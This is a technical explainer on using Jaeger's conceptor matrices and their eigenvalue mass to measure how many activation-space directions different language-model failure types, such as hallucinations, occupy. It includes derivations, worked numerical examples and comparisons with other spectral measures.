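# Conceptor matrices as a measure of the subspace that failure types occupy in neural network layers

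## Activations, layers and failure types

A conceptor is a matrix that records which directions a set of neural network activations uses and how strongly it uses each one. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from its input to its output. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014) introduced the idea for small recurrent networks, whose state at one moment feeds into their state at the next. Researchers have since applied it to large language models. The sum of a conceptor's eigenvalues, called its eigenvalue mass, is a soft count of the directions in use, so it could help compare kinds of mistake. For example, a model might sometimes invent facts and sometimes contradict a text it has just received. Each kind of mistake has its own set of activations at every layer, and the eigenvalue mass measures how many directions each set uses. Whether these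 measurements are meaningful depends on what counts as using a direction and on who sorted the mistakes.

### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of d numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. The list for one token after one layer is called an activation vector, and d is the dimension of the layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts d in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinated answers, uses activation vectors with 2,048 numbers for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 5,120 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

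In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and every token position has its own, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

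h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over the layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the token's starting vector, Attn_k is the output of the attention part of layer k, which brings in information from other positions, and MLP_k is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) The updates are additive, but each one is a nonlinear function of what the stream already holds, so the sum is simpler to write down than to interpret.

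The vector at layer 20 still contains everything that layers 1 to 19 added, except what later components have cancelled by adding its negative; Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this. Measurements from neighbouring layers are therefore far from independent, and a direction in use at layer 20 may have been in use since layer 3. Individual coordinates also have no special meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model with the same behaviour. A sensible count of directions should not change under such a rotation, so counting active coordinates is unsuitable.

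### A cloud, its directions and its eigenvalues

Running 500 inputs through a model and keeping one activation vector per input from the same layer gives 500 points in a space of several thousand dimensions. In his first example, Jaeger drove a network of 100 neurons with a sine wave, collected its states over time, and treated them as a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. His shorter, informal paper *Conceptors* (2014) illustrates the three-dimensional case, where three input patterns give three clouds, each wrapped in an ellipsoid with "thick" and "flat" sides. The aim is to capture the cloud's shape. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) notes that reducing a cloud to its average discards the correlations between activations, and with them the cloud's spread.

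A cloud of points in three dimensions can be nearly flat, like a thin oval cushion centred on the origin. A direction is an arrow v of length one, and a point x has the position vᵀx along it. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a subspace as the span of some chosen directions, which is everything that combinations of them can reach. The plane through the middle of the cushion is a two-dimensional subspace. The cloud fills all three dimensions because the cushion has some thickness, but two directions account for almost all of its spread.

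The correlation matrix R makes "almost all" precise. For N activation vectors,

R = (1/N) Σ x_i x_iᵀ,

which is a d × d matrix. For any direction v, the number vᵀRv is the average of (vᵀx)² over the set, the energy of the set along v. An eigenvector of R is a direction that R stretches without turning, so that Rv = σv, and the eigenvalue σ is the energy along it. R is symmetric and has d such directions at right angles to one another. The first has the most energy of any direction, the second has the most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on down. For the cushion the eigenvalues might be 4, 1 and 0.01. Tilting the cushion changes the eigenvectors and leaves the eigenvalues alone, which is the indifference to rotation that the residual stream calls for. The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the vectors, and no more than N of them can differ from zero.

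R is not the covariance matrix, although the two look alike. A covariance matrix Σ starts by subtracting the average vector μ from every point; R does not. The relation between them is

R = Σ + μμᵀ.

*Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors* (2021) and *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) both define R without subtracting the mean. R is called a correlation matrix, which can mislead readers trained in statistics, where the term means a covariance matrix after every coordinate is rescaled to unit variance.

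A constant offset counts as a direction in use in R but not in Σ, which measures only variation, and the difference can be large. Suppose the cushion is moved three units off the origin along its thin direction, so that μ = (0, 0, 3). The covariance eigenvalues stay at 4, 1 and 0.01, because the points differ from one another exactly as before. The eigenvalues of R become 9.01, 4 and 1, and the largest now belongs to the direction in which the points hardly vary. In the extreme case of 500 identical vectors, the covariance matrix is zero, but R still has one large eigenvalue.

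Raw and centred activations give versions of R that answer different questions, and neither is correct in general. For language models, the difference may well matter in practice. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report that the activations of Qwen-2.5-3B collapse into very few principal components, and a large average vector shared by all inputs could produce such a pattern in an uncentred R. Preprocessing can also centre the activations without anyone deciding to do so for R. *Grounding Probes* centres and rescales every coordinate before fitting its classifier, so an R computed after that step would no longer contain the shared average.

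### Failure labels

A failure type is a labelled class of wrong outputs, such as invented facts or answers that contradict a given text. A person or program assigns the labels based on the model's output rather than its activations, and there is no standard way to do this. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 different frameworks for the word "hallucination" alone, and uses the word for every kind of error.

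Their labels depended on many decisions. They marked answers as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers, mostly with automatic rules and in one case with the help of a language model, and they dropped refusals. To sort questions by type of error, they drew 30 answers to each question and looked at the distribution, for instance whether the same wrong answer came up in at least half of the draws. The error-type labels therefore describe how the model behaves on a question over many attempts, but the activations came from a single answer, generated by always picking the likeliest next token. The label and the vector thus describe slightly different things, which isn't a flaw.

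*LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a test of matrix calculations, uses an automated pipeline to classify failures. The pipeline found 436 hallucination failures, with 17 on 3×3 matrices, 107 on 4×4 and 312 on 5×5. On questions that ask for the eigenvalues of a 5×5 matrix, 205 of the 237 hallucination failures were of one subtype, complete collapse. A set of 5×5 activations labelled as complete collapse would therefore come mostly from one kind of question, and any distinctive shape in the cloud of activations could be due to the question as easily as to the failure.

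### Which token

A language model produces an activation vector at every token of the prompt and its answer. Building a point cloud with one point per input requires a rule for choosing among these vectors, and that rule largely determines what the cloud represents.

The vector at the last token of the prompt is computed before the model answers, so it is identical whether the model then answers correctly or not. It can contain information about the question, and perhaps about how likely the model is to answer it correctly, but not about which answer the model gave. Vectors from the answer's own tokens can contain that information. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of the answer, and *Grounding Probes* averages over all tokens of the response. *Grounding Probes* excludes the source passage and the question because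 faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage share those tokens. It takes its activations from an observer model that reads the response, which need not be the model that wrote it.

Orgad and colleagues measured how much the choice of token matters. They trained simple classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones at different tokens and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on TriviaQA's trivia questions, the score was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last generated token, and 0.85 at the tokens that contain the answer itself ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut). On a set of maths problems, the scores at the same positions were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92. These scores don't measure how many directions errors occupy, but a vector that holds less information about an error is less likely to reveal the subspace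 the error occupies.

Averaging the token vectors within each answer also discards their variation. Within one answer, the average of x xᵀ over the tokens equals the outer product of the averaged vector with itself plus the covariance of the tokens around that average, and averaging first removes the covariance. If every answer carries equal weight, the averaged vectors can never have more energy in any direction than the separate tokens, and they will normally have less. Counts of directions from averaged vectors and from single tokens are therefore not comparable, even for the same model, layer and answers.

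Some existing detectors use only the token vectors of a single response. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) describes one, the hidden score, which is the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of inner products between those vectors. This is also an eigenvalue measure on the residual stream, but it gives one number per response, and comparing failure types requires one number per class.

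### Filling a direction and telling classes apart

The phrase "the subspace of a failure type" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean the directions that the activations of that type fill, which R describes. It can also mean the directions that separate that type from others, which a probe is used to find. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activation vectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of their coordinates.

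If one copy of the cushion sits three units above the origin and another sits three units below it, a probe that checks the sign of the third coordinate separates them almost without error. Yet R is the same matrix for both, since μμᵀ does not change when μ becomes −μ, so any count of directions based on R is also the same. Two failure types can therefore have equal counts whether or not their activations are similar. *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering* (2025), which studies models that describe images, looks directly for the directions that separate two groups. It builds one matrix from hallucinated and truthful captions together, and the large eigenvalues of that matrix mark the directions along which the two diverge most. An eigenvalue of R instead measures the mean squared activation of a single failure type along a direction.

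Even the separating directions may not be unique. Naowarat and colleagues used two estimation methods to look for a person's gender in the vectors that the language model BERT produces for short biographies. Both methods found a subspace from which a classifier could predict gender as accurately as from the full vector. With one method, much of the gender information could also be recovered from the rest of the vector. This redundancy weakens any claim to have found the only subspace that encodes gender.

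A probe also does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To test this, researchers intervene by changing the activations during a run and observing the output. Barez and colleagues describe two common forms of intervention. Amnesic probing removes a probe's direction w from the activation vector h, replacing h with h − (hᵀw/‖w‖²)w, and checks whether performance drops. If it does not, the model may still hold a second copy of the information. Activation patching copies part of the activations from one input's run into another's and checks whether the output follows. Probing and intervention can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models trained to count objects. A probe could read the count from some final-layer tokens, although patching them changed nothing. Patching some middle-layer tokens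 flipped the prediction, although a probe recovered little from them.

### The question

To test whether one failure type uses more directions than another, R can be computed for each type at each layer, with the same token rule, and the falloff of the eigenvalues compared. A wider spread for invented facts than for contradictions would mean that the activation vectors for invented facts vary in more ways or have an offset that adds a direction. This might be because "invented fact" covers several different breakdowns, or just as well because the questions that draw inventions range over more topics. A gap that opened at one particular layer would at least suggest where to try an intervention, which a single figure for the whole model could not do.

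The usual way to count directions is to keep a fixed number of principal components, say ten, which treats the tenth as fully in use and the eleventh as absent. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that looking only at the top of the spectrum discards medium-energy directions that are informative for steering a model. A conceptor, R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, gives a soft count by assigning each direction a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its eigenvalue. Two sets with the same ten leading eigenvalues can therefore receive different counts if their remaining eigenvalues differ.

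## The conceptor matrix of 2014 and its eigenvalue mass

Jaeger arrived at this formula while working on how to store several patterns in one recurrent network. He drove a network of 100 neurons with four input patterns in turn, then recomputed its connection weights so that it could continue each pattern without input. Two patterns were sine waves with periods of about 8.83 and 9.83 steps, and the other two were slightly different versions of a random sequence that repeats every five steps. A network that has learned one pattern this way will reproduce it, but a network that stores all four in the same weights behaves unpredictably once the input stops, because nothing selects one pattern over the others.

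Each pattern has its own cloud of states, so a filter that kept the network inside that cloud might bring the pattern back. A projection matrix is the obvious candidate, since it leaves every vector in a chosen subspace unchanged and removes any component perpendicular to it. This is easy for the five-step patterns, whose states span only five dimensions. The states for a sine wave span all 100, most of them with negligible energy, and projecting onto the whole space changes nothing. Keeping only the strongest directions would help, but Jaeger considered the number to keep "essentially arbitrary". He wanted a matrix close to a projection, with an adjustable setting for how many directions pass through it.

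Multiplying the network's state by such a matrix C at every step solved the retrieval problem. At α = 10, the network reproduced all four patterns, including both members of each similar pair. The definition of C requires only a set of vectors, not a recurrent network, and Jaeger notes in his shorter paper that the type of recurrent network does not matter. The same calculation therefore works on activation vectors from a transformer layer.

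### Deriving the matrix

For activation vectors x_1, …, x_N with d entries each, the conceptor is the d × d matrix C that minimises

(1/N) Σ ‖x_i − Cx_i‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C and the aperture α is a positive number. The sum over the vectors is the average squared error in copying them through C, and it vanishes when C is the identity matrix I. The penalty α⁻²‖C‖² vanishes when C is the zero matrix. Without the penalty, the identity would be a perfect solution for any data and would reveal nothing about them. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors* describes the aim as a matrix that acts as the identity on a pattern's own states and as the zero matrix on unwanted components. Jaeger calls the result "a regularized identity map".

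Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the cost becomes

tr[(I − C)R(I − C)ᵀ] + α⁻² tr(CCᵀ),

so the data enter only through the correlation matrix R. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

−2(I − C)R + 2α⁻²C = 0,

C(R + α⁻²I) = R,

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

R has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of R + α⁻²I is at least α⁻² and the inverse exists. The penalty also makes the objective strictly convex, so this C is its only minimizer.

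Now let v be an eigenvector of R, with Rv = σv. Then (R + α⁻²I)v = (σ + α⁻²)v, so the inverse divides v by σ + α⁻², and

Cv = γv, with γ = σ/(σ + α⁻²).

C has the same eigenvectors as R and replaces each energy σ with a weight γ that is at least 0 and always below 1. Each weight can also be derived separately by minimizing the loss for its direction. If C copies a fraction γ of the direction, the loss is (1 − γ)²σ for the part left out plus a penalty of α⁻²γ². This loss is smallest at γ = σ/(σ + α⁻²), where it equals α⁻²γ.

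The eigenvalue mass is the sum of the weights,

m = Σ γ_j = tr C,

and the quota is m/d. Jaeger introduced the quota as the fraction of the network's dimensions that a conceptor claims. Since each direction costs α⁻²γ at the minimum, the whole set costs α⁻²m. The eigenvalue mass is therefore α² times the lowest cost at which any matrix can copy the set, which makes it somewhat less arbitrary than a formula for a soft count might seem.

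### A four-dimensional example

Suppose a set of four-dimensional activation vectors has a correlation matrix with eigenvalues 9, 1, 0.1 and 0. The table gives each direction's weight in three cases.

| Energy σ in R | γ at α = 1 | γ at α = 10 | γ at α = 1, every activation doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.286 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
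| Eigenvalue mass | 1.49 | 2.90 | 2.06 |
| Quota | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

A direction whose energy is exactly α⁻² has a weight of one half. This threshold falls from 1 at α = 1 to 0.01 at α = 10, so the weight of the direction with energy 0.1 rises from about 0.09 to about 0.91. The weight increases gradually with energy, from 0.1 at a ninth of the threshold to 0.9 at nine times the threshold.

As α grows, C approaches a projection onto the span of the vectors, and the mass approaches the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is 3 here. The fourth direction contains no activation, so it adds nothing to the mass at any aperture. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) uses the same construction under the name "soft projector" and bounds the distance between C and the projection. In the notation used here, the bound is √r·α⁻²/(σ_r + α⁻²), where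 r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues and σ_r is the smallest of them. For the example at α = 10, the bound is 0.157 and the actual distance is 0.091.

At very small apertures, every weight is close to α²σ, so the mass is close to α² times the average squared length of the vectors. The mass then measures how large the activations are and barely reflects how many directions they occupy. At α = 0.1, the example's mass is 0.09, and the approximation gives 0.10.

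Doubling every activation multiplies R by four and has the same effect on C as doubling α. Both give a mass of 2.06. In general, a conceptor computed from R with aperture α equals one computed from α²R with aperture 1. The term "aperture" comes from cameras, where the light that reaches the film grows with the square of the lens opening, just as the energy in a conceptor grows with the square of α. A value of α is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the activations. In Jaeger's networks, a function keeps every coordinate of the state between −1 and 1. The residual stream has no such limit, so there is little reason to expect his values of α to suit a language model.

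The mass also depends on how evenly the energy is spread across directions. If the same total energy of 10.1 were spread equally over all four directions, the mass at α = 1 would be 2.87 instead of 1.49. One set can therefore have a larger mass than another because its vectors are longer, because its energy is spread more evenly, or both.

### Computing the mass

The computation for one layer and one set takes five steps.

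1. Stack the N activation vectors as the rows of an N × d matrix X.
2. Form R = XᵀX/N, which takes on the order of Nd² multiplications.
3. Find the eigenvalues σ_1, …, σ_d of R, at a cost that grows with d³.
4. Convert each σ into γ = σ/(σ + α⁻²).
5. Add up the weights to get the mass, and divide by d to get the quota.

Saving the eigenvalues of R as well as the final sum is worthwhile because steps 4 and 5 then give the mass at any other aperture with little extra computation. Someone who has only C and α can recover the energies from σ = α⁻²γ/(1 − γ), but rounding errors become a problem when γ is very close to 1.

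In a layer with d = 5,120, R has about 26 million entries. If there are fewer vectors than dimensions, we can find the same mass with less computation from the N × N matrix K = XXᵀ/N, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of activation vectors, divided by N. If Ku = σu and σ is not zero, multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives R(Xᵀu) = σ(Xᵀu), so σ is also an eigenvalue of R. The same argument works in reverse, so K and R share all their nonzero eigenvalues, and the zeros add nothing to the mass. With 500 vectors, K has 250,000 entries, and finding its eigenvalues takes roughly a thousandth of the computation needed for R.

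The full conceptor is also available through the smaller matrix:

C = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + Nα⁻²I)⁻¹X.

The conceptor matrix has the same form as the soft projector in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* when the vectors are written as columns and the regulariser equals Nα⁻².

Even direct computation is practical. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues invert a dense d × d matrix at every layer and report about 30 seconds per concept for Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. They used 200 sentences per concept, so they could have computed the mass alone from a 200 × 200 matrix per layer. When vectors arrive in a stream, Jaeger also gives a rule that adjusts C after each one and approaches the same matrix as the step size shrinks.

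### The limit from samples and dimensions

The mass is always less than min(N, d). R is a sum of N terms x_i x_iᵀ, each of rank at most 1, so at most N of its d eigenvalues are nonzero. A zero eigenvalue gives γ = 0, and every other eigenvalue gives γ < 1. The mass is therefore a sum of at most min(N, d) nonzero numbers, each below 1.

In language models, N often limits the mass. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 200 sentences, so the ceiling was 200. At α = 10, averaged over layers, they found masses between 196.4 and 198.3 for three concepts in two Gemma models, and between 188.7 and 193.8 in Qwen-2.5-3B. The concepts ranked in the same order in all three models, which they interpret as a sign of how complex each concept is. That may be right, but the masses in the Gemma models are all within two per cent of the ceiling, where the mass mostly reflects the number of sentences.

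The quota is even easier to misread. In the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen-2.5-3B, 200 sentences cannot produce a quota above 0.098. A mass of 188.7 corresponds to a quota of 0.092, which means that the sentences have filled almost every direction that 200 vectors can fill, not that the concept occupies nine per cent of the layer. For the same reason, comparing sets of unequal size at a large aperture partly compares their sizes.

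### Ridge regression

Statisticians know this sum under another name. Suppose each input also has a number y_i, such as the length of the model's answer, and someone tries to predict it from the activation vector with a weighted sum wᵀx_i. Ridge regression chooses the w that minimises

Σ (y_i − wᵀx_i)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ penalises large weights. The vector of predictions is then Hy, with

H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

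The effective degrees of freedom of the fit are tr H. The i-th diagonal entry of H is the change in the prediction for input i when y_i increases by one unit, and tr H is the sum of these sensitivities. With no penalty and d linearly independent columns in X, tr H equals d, the number of weights. A penalty lowers tr H because it makes the weights respond less to the data.

The eigenvalues of H have the form s²/(s² + λ), where s is a singular value of X (the square root of an eigenvalue of XᵀX). Since XᵀX = NR, each s² equals Nσ. Choosing λ = Nα⁻² gives

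Nσ/(Nσ + Nα⁻²) = σ/(σ + α⁻²) = γ,

and so tr H = tr C. The four-dimensional example has a mass of 1.49 at α = 1, which means that a ridge regression with λ = N would have four weights but only the flexibility of about one and a half. The conceptor is itself a ridge regression with this penalty. Each row of C holds the weights that predict one coordinate of x from all the coordinates of x.

H does not depend on the values y_i, so a regression that predicts a failure label from these activations has the same number of effective degrees of freedom as one that predicts random numbers. The mass measures how flexible such a probe would be on this set, but not whether it would succeed.

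The diagonal of H also gives each input's share of the mass. The i-th entry is x_iᵀ(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹x_i/N, a number between 0 and 1, and the entries add up to m. At a large aperture, an input whose activation vector points in a direction no other vector shares can contribute close to 1, while hundreds of near-identical inputs together contribute about 1. The entries are useful for checking failure sets, where a few odd inputs could account for much of a small difference in mass.

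### The Wiener filter

A Wiener filter is the linear filter that recovers a signal from a noisy version of it with the smallest average squared error. To get C from this definition, let x be an activation vector from the set, and let n be noise with mean zero that is uncorrelated with x and has energy α⁻² in every direction. An observer sees only x + n and estimates x as W(x + n). The average squared error is

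E‖x − W(x + n)‖² = E‖x − Wx‖² + α⁻²‖W‖².

The cross terms average to zero, and the penalty on W is the average energy of the noise that passes through it, E‖Wn‖². The right-hand side is the cost function that defines a conceptor, so the best W is C. Each weight γ is the signal's share of the total energy along its direction. The aperture sets the assumed noise energy, which is 0.01 per direction at α = 10.

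The conceptor is exactly equivalent to the Wiener filter in this model, where noise is added to the recorded activations, but this does not guarantee that the mass ignores noise already in the recordings. If every direction of the recorded data includes noise of energy ν, then R includes it too, and the best filter for recovering the clean vectors has weights (σ − ν)/σ. This filter gives a direction containing only noise (σ = ν) a weight of zero, whereas a conceptor with α⁻² = ν gives it a weight of one half. A thousand such directions would add 500 to the mass, provided there were enough samples to span them.

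### Other counts on the same spectrum

Several other measures turn a list of eigenvalues into a number of directions without an aperture. The participation ratio is

(Σ σ_j)² / Σ σ_j²,

which is 1 when one direction has all the energy and d when all directions have equal energy. For the example it is 10.1²/82.01 = 1.24. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a paper on how alike the outputs of language models are, applies it to text embeddings. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, apply it to the feed-forward networks inside transformer layers.

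Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p_j log p_j), where p_j = σ_j/Σσ is each direction's share of the energy. For the example it is 1.46. Explained variance is the share of the energy in the leading directions, here 89 per cent for the strongest one and 99 per cent for the strongest two. Turning it into a count of directions requires a cutoff. Jha and Reagen avoid the cutoff with early eigenvalue enrichment, which averages how far the cumulative share lies above that of a perfectly even spectrum. The example scores 0.69, where 0 means even and the maximum in four dimensions is 0.75.

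Papers use the names "effective rank" and "participation ratio" for different formulas, so comparing published values requires checking the formula first. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes effective rank from squared singular values, which for an activation matrix gives the same shares as the eigenvalues of R. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the unsquared singular values of weight matrices. Using unsquared values in the example would give 2.19. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses the name participation ratio for the exponential of the entropy, which would give 1.46 in the example, while the usual participation ratio gives 1.24.

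Changes in the data also affect the measures differently. The table shows the original example, the same set with every activation doubled, and a version in which the strongest direction has an energy of 900 instead of 9.

| Measure | Original | Activations doubled | 900 in place of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue mass, α = 1 | 1.49 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| Eigenvalue mass, α = 10 | 2.90 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
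| Participation ratio | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Effective rank | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.01 |
| Share of the strongest direction | 89% | 89% | 99.9% |

The doubled activations show that the near-agreement between effective rank and the mass at α = 1 in the original column is a coincidence. Participation ratio, effective rank and explained variance depend only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, while the mass also depends on the size of the activations. This gives the first three measures an advantage for comparing layers, whose activations can differ greatly in size.

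The mass is more useful than the participation ratio or effective rank when one direction is much stronger than the rest. Each direction adds at most 1 to the mass, so the weaker directions still contribute noticeably, whereas the other two measures fall to almost exactly 1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* centres its embeddings before computing the participation ratio or effective rank, and reports smaller values without centring because the mean direction then dominates the spectrum. Jha and Reagen also centre their activations.

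Whether the mean is removed matters less for the mass. With the mean left in, R equals the covariance matrix plus the rank-1 term μμᵀ. If the eigenvalues are sorted by size, adding this term lowers none of them and raises each one no further than the next larger eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The increases in γ therefore don't overlap within the range from 0 to 1, and they sum to less than 1, so leaving the mean in adds at most one direction to the count. For the cushion three units off the origin, the mass at α = 1 is 1.31 with the mean removed and 2.20 with it left in. This difference of 0.89 is large in three dimensions but negligible in a mass of 190.

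A long tail of weak directions has the opposite effect. Suppose the example gains 1,000 further directions with an energy of 0.001 each, or 1 in total. The participation ratio rises from 1.24 to 1.50 and effective rank from 1.46 to 3.56. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* likewise observes that effective rank is more sensitive to the tail. The mass rises from 2.9 to 93.8 at α = 10, but only from 1.49 to 2.49 at α = 1. The choice of aperture therefore determines whether the thousand directions count, and no function of the eigenvalues can establish whether they are faint but real structure or noise.

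### Choosing the aperture

In most of his demonstrations, Jaeger chose the aperture α by experiment and visual inspection. The sine waves and five-step patterns worked at α = 10. For four chaotic signals in a network of 500 neurons, apertures between 630 and 1,000 gave the best reproductions. He then proposed two ways to automate the choice and described both as purely heuristic.

One of them uses the attenuation, the share of the signal's energy that the conceptor removes while the network runs under its control. As α increases, the attenuation falls to a minimum, and in his experiments the network reproduced its patterns best near that minimum. Measuring the attenuation requires running the network with C in the loop. That makes sense for steering a model, but it can't be done with recorded activations alone.

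The other criterion needs only the conceptor. It picks the α at which ‖C‖² changes fastest with the logarithm of α. In terms of the weights, that rate of change is

4 Σ γ_j²(1 − γ_j),

and a single direction contributes most at γ = 2/3, when its energy is twice the threshold. Jaeger found that the maximum largely coincided with the best performance, except that for the five-step patterns it suggested a slightly small aperture. He thought this criterion might suit tasks where conceptors classify a network's activity without influencing it, and measuring failure types is closer to that than to retrieval.

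In the four-dimensional example, the criterion does not clearly favor one aperture. It peaks at 0.88 near α = 1.3 but stays above 0.83 from α = 1 to α = 3.5, while the mass rises from 1.49 to 2.47. An aperture that is nearly optimal by this criterion can therefore give a count that is off by one direction out of three.

Using the criterion separately for each failure type would create another problem, because each type would get its own energy threshold. A direction with the same energy could then count fully for invented facts and barely for contradictions. Separate apertures would remove the effect of scale, since a set with doubled activations would receive half the aperture and its mass would not change. But a comparison at a fixed threshold needs one α for all the sets. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use α = 10 throughout when they compare concepts, although for steering they tried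 nine apertures from 0.001 to 10 and kept the best at each layer.

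## Comparing two conceptors

Two sets of activations can have the same eigenvalue mass without sharing any direction. For example, if one set fills the first two coordinates of a four-dimensional layer and another fills the last two with the same energies, their masses are equal. Two sets that partly overlap are more useful for testing the tools that compare directions. Let A be the set from the earlier example, with energies 9, 1, 0.1 and 0 along four directions, and let B have the same energies in reverse order along the same directions. Both have a mass of 1.49 at α = 1, although B has no energy in A's strongest direction.

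### NOT, AND and OR

Jaeger defined three operations on conceptors and named them after the operations of logic. NOT is the simplest:

¬C = I − C.

It turns each weight γ into 1 − γ, so ¬C passes whatever C blocks, and its mass is d − m.

OR comes from merging data. Suppose an input switches at random between two patterns and spends half its time in each. If the patterns separately give correlation matrices R and Q, the mixture gives (R + Q)/2. Jaeger dropped the division by 2 and defined

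C ∨ B = (R + Q)(R + Q + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where C and B are the conceptors of R and Q at the same aperture α. OR therefore amounts to adding the two correlation matrices.

AND follows from the other two through de Morgan's law, the rule of logic that "p and q" is equivalent to "not (not p or not q)". When both matrices have inverses, this gives

C ∧ B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹,

which is the conceptor of (R⁻¹ + Q⁻¹)⁻¹.

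If R and Q share an eigenvector, with energies σ and τ, then OR has energy σ + τ along it and AND has στ/(σ + τ), like resistors in series and in parallel. In terms of the two weights a and b,

AND = ab/(a + b − ab), OR = (a + b − 2ab)/(1 − ab).

At α = 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to energies of 9 and 1. Combining them with OR gives an energy of 10 and a weight of 0.909, and combining them with AND gives an energy of 0.9 and a weight of 0.474. The table shows the results of the formulas for sets A and B.

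| Direction | A | B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.524 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.900 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Mass | 1.49 | 1.49 | 2.51 | 0.17 | 2.85 |

NOT can also be interpreted in terms of data. If R is invertible, ¬C is the conceptor of R⁻¹ with aperture 1/α. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* gives a formula that keeps the aperture at α, which agrees with I − C only when α = 1. At α = 10, that formula gives a direction with energy 1 a weight of 0.990, while I − C gives it 0.0099. Computing I − C directly avoids this error.

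### Why a Venn diagram of masses misleads

Combining a soft conceptor with itself changes it, whereas "p and p" in ordinary logic is just p. AND reduces a weight of 0.5 to 0.333, and OR raises it to 0.667. Jaeger shows that C ∧ C is C with its aperture divided by √2, and C ∨ C is C with its aperture multiplied by √2. Weights of exactly 0 or 1 do not change, and weights near those values change little, so the effect is strongest for directions with intermediate weights, which distinguish a conceptor from a projection.

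Strock, Rougier and Hinaut (2020), in *Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors*, proposed a repair. They replace R + Q with a weighted average, βR + (1 − β)Q, and change AND to match:

C ∧_β B = (βC⁻¹ + (1 − β)B⁻¹)⁻¹.

With the averaged OR, combining C with itself now returns C. If β is the first set's share of the data points, the averaged OR is exactly the conceptor of the pooled data. The disadvantage is that averaging dilutes directions that only one set uses. At β = 0.5, a direction with weight 0.9 in one set and 0 in the other gets 0.818 in the averaged OR, while Jaeger's OR leaves it at 0.9. Jaeger's OR therefore suits questions about which directions either set uses, while the averaged OR describes a typical member of the pooled set.

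Jaeger notes that absorption, A = A ∧ (A ∨ B), also fails for conceptors. If both weights are 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.4. Distributivity fails too, even for exact projections. With three different lines in a plane, the first lies inside the plane that the other two span but shares no direction with either. Invented facts may therefore share more with all other failures together than with each failure type separately.

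A Venn diagram would require the masses of AND and OR to add up to the two original masses. For weights of 0.9 and 0.5, they give 1.383 instead of 1.4. For A and B the total is 3.01 instead of 2.98. With a shared eigenvector, the error in each direction is

ab(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − a − b) / ((a + b − ab)(1 − ab)),

which is positive when a + b is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. These errors are small, and one might be tempted to ignore them.

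The errors can be far larger when the eigenvectors differ. Suppose two sets each have energy 9 along a single direction, and the two directions are one degree apart. At α = 1, each set has a mass of 0.9 and their OR has a mass of 0.949, so the two sets look almost identical. But their AND is exactly zero, because Jaeger's full definition first intersects the two spans when conceptors have zero eigenvalues, and two different lines meet only at the origin. The masses of AND and OR then total 0.949 instead of 1.8.

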